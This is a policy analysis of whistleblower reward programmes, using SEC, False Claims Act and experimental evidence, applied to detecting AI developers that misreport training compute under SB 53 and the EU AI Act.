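None of these studies measures how many people know a model's true training compute. Employees can probably work out a rough total without much difficulty. A researcher who knows that a conventional model has 1 trillion parameters and trained on 17 trillion tokens can multiply those two numbers together, then by six, to get 1.02 × 10^26 operations. Infrastructure engineers can see the chip-hours, and finance staff can see the cloud bill.

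Fewer people would recognise a miscount, because they would have to know which stages the law includes, whether other teams or affiliates had done some of the training, and what total the company was relying on. OpenAI's 287 listed contributors to GPT-4 are therefore a poor guide to the number of potential whistleblowers. Since no American state asks companies for this total, an engineer may have no official figure to compare with her logs.

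Suppose 24 people know the true compute, half of them understand the counting rule, and a quarter of that half think a miscount is serious enough to report. If each of the remaining three has an independent 10 per cent chance of going to the authorities, the chance that at least one does is about 27 per cent. If all 24 understood the rule and thought a miscount was serious enough to report, it would be about 92 per cent. These numbers are invented, and colleagues influence one another, but the example shows how much the chance of a report depends on whether staff see the count as important.

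Many employees may not see an undercounted compute total as serious enough to report. A total that leaves out some synthetic data has no visible victim, and an engineer could reasonably regard the omission as a dispute between lawyers. The AI staff who have spoken out mostly did so about danger, and whistleblowers in the older cases also had moral motives. Someone who learned that managers had hidden a training run to skip safety tests would have a much stronger reason to act than someone who noticed a wrong number in a spreadsheet.

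Reports may also come too late. At least two-thirds of the whistleblowers in the 30 cases first reported within a year of discovering the wrongdoing, which is fast for a fraud that lasts several years. But a training run can finish in about four months, so a report made within a year could still arrive after the model's release. Half of the 30 whistleblowers reported internally first, and if the engineer does the same by telling her manager, the people who arranged the miscount may have time to delete the logs.

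A company or a legislature could make a miscount easier to recognise by having the people who ran the jobs see the final figure and a list of the stages it includes, and confirm their own part. An engineer whose stage was missing would know that the total was wrong and have a document to prove it. But anyone who had confirmed a false figure might fear admitting it. Between 20 and 33 per cent of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample had taken some part in the wrongdoing, so this fear need not stop everyone from reporting. A rule that let staff correct an earlier confirmation without punishment would still help.

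## Statistics, experiments and models of whistleblower rewards

An engineer who thinks a false compute count is a matter for lawyers might still report it if the government paid her to. Most evidence on whether reward programmes work comes from finance and healthcare, where the United States has run them for years.

### How the SEC pays whistleblowers

The SEC, which regulates the sale of shares and other investments in the United States, runs the best-known programme. Congress created the programme in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. A whistleblower must volunteer original information, drawn from her own knowledge or analysis, before officials ask her about the matter. If the information leads to a successful case with sanctions above $1 million, the SEC must pay her between 10 and 30 per cent of what it collects. The money comes from a fund financed by sanctions on violators.

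The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) explains how officials set the award percentage. If they expect a 30 per cent award to be no more than $5 million and nothing counts against the whistleblower, they normally pay that amount. In larger cases, they consider how much the information mattered and how much the whistleblower helped. The whistleblower may get more for also reporting inside the company, and less for taking part in the misconduct or waiting unreasonably long to report it.

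The SEC pays whistleblowers a share of the money it collects, not of the amount a court orders. In September 2025 it granted an award to a whistleblower who had saved its staff considerable time, but paid nothing because it had not yet collected any money in the case.

| Fiscal year | Tips | People awarded | Total awards | Average per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 24,980 | 47 | $255 million | $5.4 million |
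| 2025 | 27,000 | 48 | $60 million | $1.3 million |
| 2026 | 26,000 | 65 | $158 million | $2.4 million |

The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024* (2024) gives the award figures for 2024, and Beri and Baker give the number of tips. For 2026, the award figures come from Smoak's *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* (2026), and the number of tips comes from the National Law Review's *2026 SEC Enforcement Results* (2026).

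In 2024 there was one award for roughly every 530 tips. This understates the odds for a serious informant, because two people sent more than 14,000 of that year's tips. Without their tips, the ratio is about one in 230. Awards also tend to come well after the tips that earned them, so neither ratio measures the success rate of that year's tips.

The SEC's award totals depend on how many cases it brings. It paid about $600 million in awards in 2023, when it brought 784 enforcement actions. In 2026 it brought 348, the fewest in more than three decades. Fewer cases now will probably mean fewer awards in a few years, even if just as many people send tips.

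### When evasion pays

Economists often model a rule-breaker as someone weighing a gamble. Evasion pays when

gain > chance of detection × penalty

Suppose a developer with $20 billion in turnover could gain $100 million by hiding its compute count and releasing a model three months sooner. The maximum fine under the EU AI Act would be $600 million. If the chance that the evasion is detected and proven is 10 per cent, the expected fine is $60 million and evasion is profitable. At 30 per cent, the expected fine rises to $180 million, which exceeds the gain. A reward that persuades one more engineer to come forward could raise the chance by that much without any change to the fine.

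In California, the same developer might face six maximum penalties of $1 million each. Even if it were certain to be caught, it would still be $94 million ahead. A reward can only raise the chance of detection, so it cannot make up for a penalty that is far too small.

The condition leaves out reputation and court orders, which may matter more to a large company than a fine. It also treats the company as a single decision-maker, although an executive may collect a bonus for an early release and leave before the company is fined. Still, Leder-Luis and Malani (2025), in *The Economics of Healthcare Fraud*, attribute healthcare fraud partly to expected penalties that are too low, as the condition would predict.

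In Givati's 2016 model, which Beri and Baker summarise, the best reward rises with the wrongdoer's gain from breaking the law and with what the whistleblower stands to lose by reporting it. Both are high in AI, where a company may gain a lead over its rivals and an engineer may lose a very well-paid career. The reward should also stay below the penalty. If the penalty were $1 million and the reward $1.5 million, a company and an employee could arrange a violation, have the employee report it and share the extra $500,000.

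Larger rewards can weaken deterrence if they lead to fines against innocent companies. A company that expects a fine whatever it does gains little by obeying the law. With false convictions included, evasion pays when

gain > (chance of a fine if guilty − chance of a fine if innocent) × penalty

In the European example, if a guilty developer has a 30 per cent chance of a fine and an innocent one has a 15 per cent chance, evasion adds only $90 million to the expected fine. That is less than the $100 million head start, so evasion is profitable again. False tips weaken deterrence in this way only if the authority believes them, so careful investigation matters more than the number of false tips.

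### Whether money brings more reports

The main statistical evidence on who exposes fraud comes from *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* by Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2010. They started with 2,171 shareholder lawsuits against companies from 1996 to 2004, kept those against American companies with at least $750 million in assets, and removed cases that courts had dismissed or that had settled for less than $3 million. This left 216 alleged frauds, including Enron and WorldCom.

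For each fraud, they read about 800 news articles to find who first exposed it. The press often called someone else the whistleblower. For example, they credited the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal* with exposing Enron, rather than Sherron Watkins, the executive the public remembers. Employees exposed 17 per cent of the frauds, auditors 10 per cent and the SEC 7 per cent.

"Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?" compared industries to measure the effect of financial rewards. The False Claims Act gives a whistleblower between 15 and 30 per cent of what the government recovers from a company that defrauded it. Such rewards are much more likely in healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41 per cent of the frauds in healthcare but only 14 per cent in other industries.

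Healthcare differs from other industries in more than its rewards, so Dyck and colleagues checked whether regulated industries in general had more employee whistleblowers. They found no evidence of this. The healthcare effect also remained after they allowed for the number of management layers in each industry's companies, which could matter because employees in a flatter company may see more of what executives do.

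If the overall share is 17 per cent, though, only about one fraud in nine can have been in healthcare, so the 41 per cent probably represents around ten employees or fewer. The often repeated average reward of $46.7 million comes from three settled cases, which paid $35 million, $35 million and $70 million.

The same study has a discouraging result for laws that, like SB 53, offer protection without money. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 gave employees of listed companies new protection. When Dyck and colleagues compared frauds from before and after the scandals that led to the Act, they found no evidence that this protection had any effect. The share of frauds exposed by auditors, who got stricter duties in the same period, rose from 6 to 24 per cent. The sample ends in 2004, so employees had little time to learn about their new rights, and a small effect would have been hard to see.

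Laboratory experiments avoid the problem of comparing different industries. In a typical design, one participant can break a rule for money, and another who sees it can report it at some personal loss. The researchers randomly choose whom to offer a reward, so a large enough difference in reporting between the groups must come from the reward rather than from differences between the people in them.

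According to Beri and Baker, a 2023 review of these experiments by Wallmeier found that financial rewards make people more likely to report wrongdoing. The review found conflicting results on whether money displaces moral motives. Someone who would have reported out of principle may hold back if colleagues will think she did it for the money. Suppose 20 out of 100 employees would report a violation without a reward. If a reward attracts 15 others but puts off five of the original 20, the number of reports still rises to 30. So an experiment may find some displacement and still find an increase in total reports, which is what a regulator cares about.

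The healthcare figures suggest that displacement does not outweigh the attraction of money when rewards are large. A small reward may be riskier, because it can make a report look mercenary while offering the whistleblower little money. Experiments are a poor guide to how these effects would balance in AI, since participants usually play for modest sums and do not risk their careers.

The 30 famous cases that Beri and Baker collected cannot settle the question either. Eight of those whistleblowers had some financial motive, but only four used a legal process that could have paid them. Money might have been the sole motive in only one case, that of Harry Markopolos, who reported Bernard Madoff's investment fraud.

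### What companies do after a report

More reports help only if they change how companies behave. Leder-Luis (2023), in *Can Whistleblowers Root Out Public Expenditure Fraud?*, studied this effect in Medicare, the American health insurance programme for people over 65 and the disabled. He took four groups of successful False Claims Act lawsuits, with hundreds of defendants in total, and examined Medicare's spending on the kinds of treatment that the whistleblowers had called fraudulent.

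He used synthetic control to estimate what Medicare would have spent without the lawsuits. He combined spending on other types of treatment, which the lawsuits did not affect, into a series that had tracked the suspect spending before the whistleblowers sued. The estimated effect is the difference between the two series afterwards. Spending on few treatments rises as fast as spending on a fraudulent one, so he also shifted some of the comparison series in time to match a rapid rise in one period with a similar rise in another.

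He found that the lawsuits saved Medicare $18.9 billion in the five years after they began, compared with $1.9 billion in settlements. The estimate accounts for doctors who switched to a substitute treatment, but not for other frauds that the lawsuits may have discouraged, so the full saving could be larger. The federal government spent less than $108.5 million on all such litigation in 2018.

These were among the largest successful cases, and a typical lawsuit probably saves less. Some of the drop in spending may also have been legitimate care that doctors became afraid to bill for, although a check on one of the treatments found no harm to patients. The main limitation for a legislature deciding whether to offer rewards is that Leder-Luis measured what particular lawsuits achieved under an existing reward system, not how many of the whistleblowers would have come forward without a reward.

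*The Deterrent Effect of Employee Whistleblowing on Firms' Financial Misreporting* (Wilde 2017) examines whistleblowers who were not seeking a reward. It uses complaints from employees who said their companies had punished them for blowing the whistle. The sample covered 317 listed companies between 2003 and 2010, according to *Whistleblowing Linked to Decrease in Financial Misconduct*, an article by the American watchdog group POGO. Compared with control companies, these companies misreported less and became less aggressive in avoiding tax, and the change lasted for at least two years after the year of the complaint.

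The design assumes that both groups would otherwise have changed in the same way. That may not hold, because employees are most likely to complain when a company's conduct is unusually bad, and such a company might have improved anyway. Wilde's data also leave out whistleblowers who suffered no retaliation or never complained about it.

A leak can affect companies that nobody has accused yet. *The Deterrence Effect of Whistleblowing* (2017) used an event study, a test for sudden changes around the date of a piece of news, to examine the first leak of customer data from a bank in a tax haven. Depositors quickly moved money out of tax havens. Banks known to help with tax evasion lost market value, and those most involved lost the most, while banks with no known ties to evasion lost nothing. This pattern makes it unlikely that unrelated banking news caused the fall. Later leaks had smaller effects.

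None of these studies tests what happens when a government introduces rewards. Berger and Lee (2022) come closer, because they studied accounting fraud after Congress created the SEC programme. They concluded that such programmes are effective in "motivating managers to prevent and avoid fraud", according to Chicago Booth's *Do Whistleblowing Laws Work?*. Their result is the most relevant to a legislature that, like California's, protects whistleblowers but doesn't reward them.

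### Rewards under SB 53 and the AI Act

Neither SB 53 nor the AI Act pays rewards; both only protect whistleblowers. If legislators added the SEC's percentages, the payments would look like this:

| Penalty | Amount | 10% share | 30% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| One SB 53 violation, at the maximum | $1 million | $100,000 | $300,000 |
| Six SB 53 violations, at the maximum | $6 million | $600,000 | $1.8 million |
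| EU maximum, on $20 billion turnover | $600 million | $60 million | $180 million |

Under an exact copy of the SEC's rules, a whistleblower would receive nothing for reporting a single SB 53 violation, because SB 53 caps the penalty at $1 million and the SEC requires sanctions of more than $1 million. Even without that condition, the maximum award of $300,000 would be small compared with the nearly $2 million in equity that Daniel Kokotajlo risked by refusing OpenAI's exit agreement. Some AI researchers have far more at stake. Beri and Baker cite Sam Altman's claim that Meta offered several OpenAI employees signing bonuses of $100 million.

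A whistleblower also has to allow for the chance that the case fails. In Leder-Luis's model, she and her lawyer compare the cost of a lawsuit with the amount they expect to recover. Suppose an engineer would lose $2 million in equity by reporting and sees a 50 per cent chance that the state will win. With a 30 per cent share, the penalty would have to be about $13.3 million for the expected reward to cover her loss, which would take 14 SB 53 violations at the maximum penalty. With a 10 per cent share of the European maximum, a chance of success just over 3 per cent would be enough.

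Most whistleblowers also have moral motives, so a reward does not have to cover their whole loss and may only need to make it bearable. California could also stop tying the reward to the penalty and pay, for example, two years of the whistleblower's former salary and equity, though the state would then need another source of money. In Europe the reward could be too large, since $60 million is far more than an engineer needs and might tempt people to exaggerate. A cap of $5 million or $10 million would still exceed most people's losses.

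Some AI staff may already be able to report evasion to the SEC. If a developer hid its compute count and told investors that it complied with all AI laws, an employee could report that statement as securities fraud. She would have to show that the statement mattered to investors, which would be difficult if the developer faced a penalty of only $1 million.

### False tips, overloaded staff and delay

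Critics of rewards worry that they will attract false accusations. Dyck and colleagues checked for this by counting lawsuits that courts dismissed or that settled for less than $3 million. If the prospect of money encouraged baseless claims, healthcare should have had a larger share of these lawsuits than other industries, but it had a smaller one. This result may not apply to tips sent to an agency, which cost almost nothing to send. The study counted shareholder lawsuits, and lawyers who work for a share of the winnings have reason to turn away weak cases.

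A few people can add a lot to the SEC's workload. The SEC reported that two individuals sent about 12,000 of the 27,000 tips it received in fiscal 2025. It can permanently bar someone who files three or more frivolous claims for awards, and it barred five people that year. But that rule doesn't cover a person who sends large numbers of tips and never claims an award.

Beri and Baker report criticism that the SEC had only 30 to 50 staff to sift its tips. At the 2026 volume, each would have to handle 520 to 870 tips a year, or two to three and a half every working day. The SEC also cut its total headcount by 17 per cent in fiscal 2025, according to the law firm Outten & Golden (2026). Jarvis (2026) reports in *SEC, CFTC Whistleblower Awards Rebound From 2025 Lows* that lawyers for whistleblowers say artificial intelligence is now causing a surge of tips, although they expect some to become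 compelling cases.

An AI office would have far fewer insiders who could report to it. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, so if 1 per cent of them reported something each year, the office would receive 50 tips a year from them. Most of its workload would probably come from the public. The office could prioritise reports that include job logs or internal messages and group repeated messages from the same sender. But each serious report would take longer to check than most tips about a fraudulent investment, because officials would have to understand how the company trained the model.

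A reward can lead a whistleblower to delay reporting, because if the fraud keeps growing, so do the eventual penalty and the reward based on it. The SEC reduced eight awards in fiscal 2025 for unreasonable delay, but it does not say whether those whistleblowers were waiting for a larger reward or were afraid to report.

A whistleblower's incentive to wait would depend on how an AI law calculates its penalties. The European maximum depends on the company's turnover, so a whistleblower would gain little by waiting. Under SB 53, a large developer that denies being covered could commit a new violation every time it misses a quarterly summary of internal-use risks. An employee who reported after the first missed summary might expect an award of at most $300,000, but after five the maximum would be $1.5 million. Reducing awards for delay would weaken the incentive to wait. So would paying only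 for original information, because a colleague might report the same thing first.

Companies also object that rewards encourage employees to bypass internal channels. *Whistleblower Provisions of Dodd-Frank Deter Aggressive Financial Reporting* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) reports that companies that lobbied against the SEC programme had weaker internal compliance systems than those that did not, including less independent reporting channels. This casts doubt on their motives but does not refute the objection. The same researchers found that American shares rose relative to Canadian and global ones around key dates in the programme's creation, which suggests that investors expected it to do more good than harm, though other American news between 2009 and 2011 could also have affected prices.

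### From financial fraud to training compute

The finding that money brings more reports should apply to AI reasonably well, since it concerns how people weigh personal risk and gain. The industry studies and the experiments both support this finding, despite having different weaknesses. The size of the effect is much less certain. An engineer with millions in equity may not respond to a sum that would change a hospital clerk's life, and she may find it harder to get another job after reporting, because only a few companies train frontier models.

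The findings on Medicare savings are harder to apply to AI compute thresholds. Hundreds of hospitals billed for the same treatments, so a single group of lawsuits could change how a whole industry behaved. Leder-Luis could then measure the change in government payments. Only a handful of companies train models near 10^26 operations, and a drop in evasion would not appear in any public record. A case against one of them might still make the others more careful, as the first bank leak did in the tax havens.

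Fraud also produces money that the government can recover and share with the whistleblower, whereas a false compute count may not have cost anyone anything yet. But a reward would at least give engineers a reason to learn the counting rules, which most staff would otherwise leave to the legal department.

Some whistleblowers in the older cases had personal incentives besides money. The desire to avoid legal liability seems to have played a part in 35 per cent of the employee cases that Dyck and colleagues examined. SB 53 fines companies, so an engineer who keeps quiet about a false count has little to fear from the law. If she had to sign the count herself, she might blow the whistle on a false one to protect herself, even without a reward.

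Whistleblowers in the large False Claims Act cases waited five to ten years for their money. An engineer who loses her job needs income long before that. An AI whistleblower programme could pay part of the reward when officials confirm the true compute count, and the rest after the state collects the penalty. The early payment would cost the state money if it later lost the case, but it would give the engineer a reason to report while there was still time to test the model before release.
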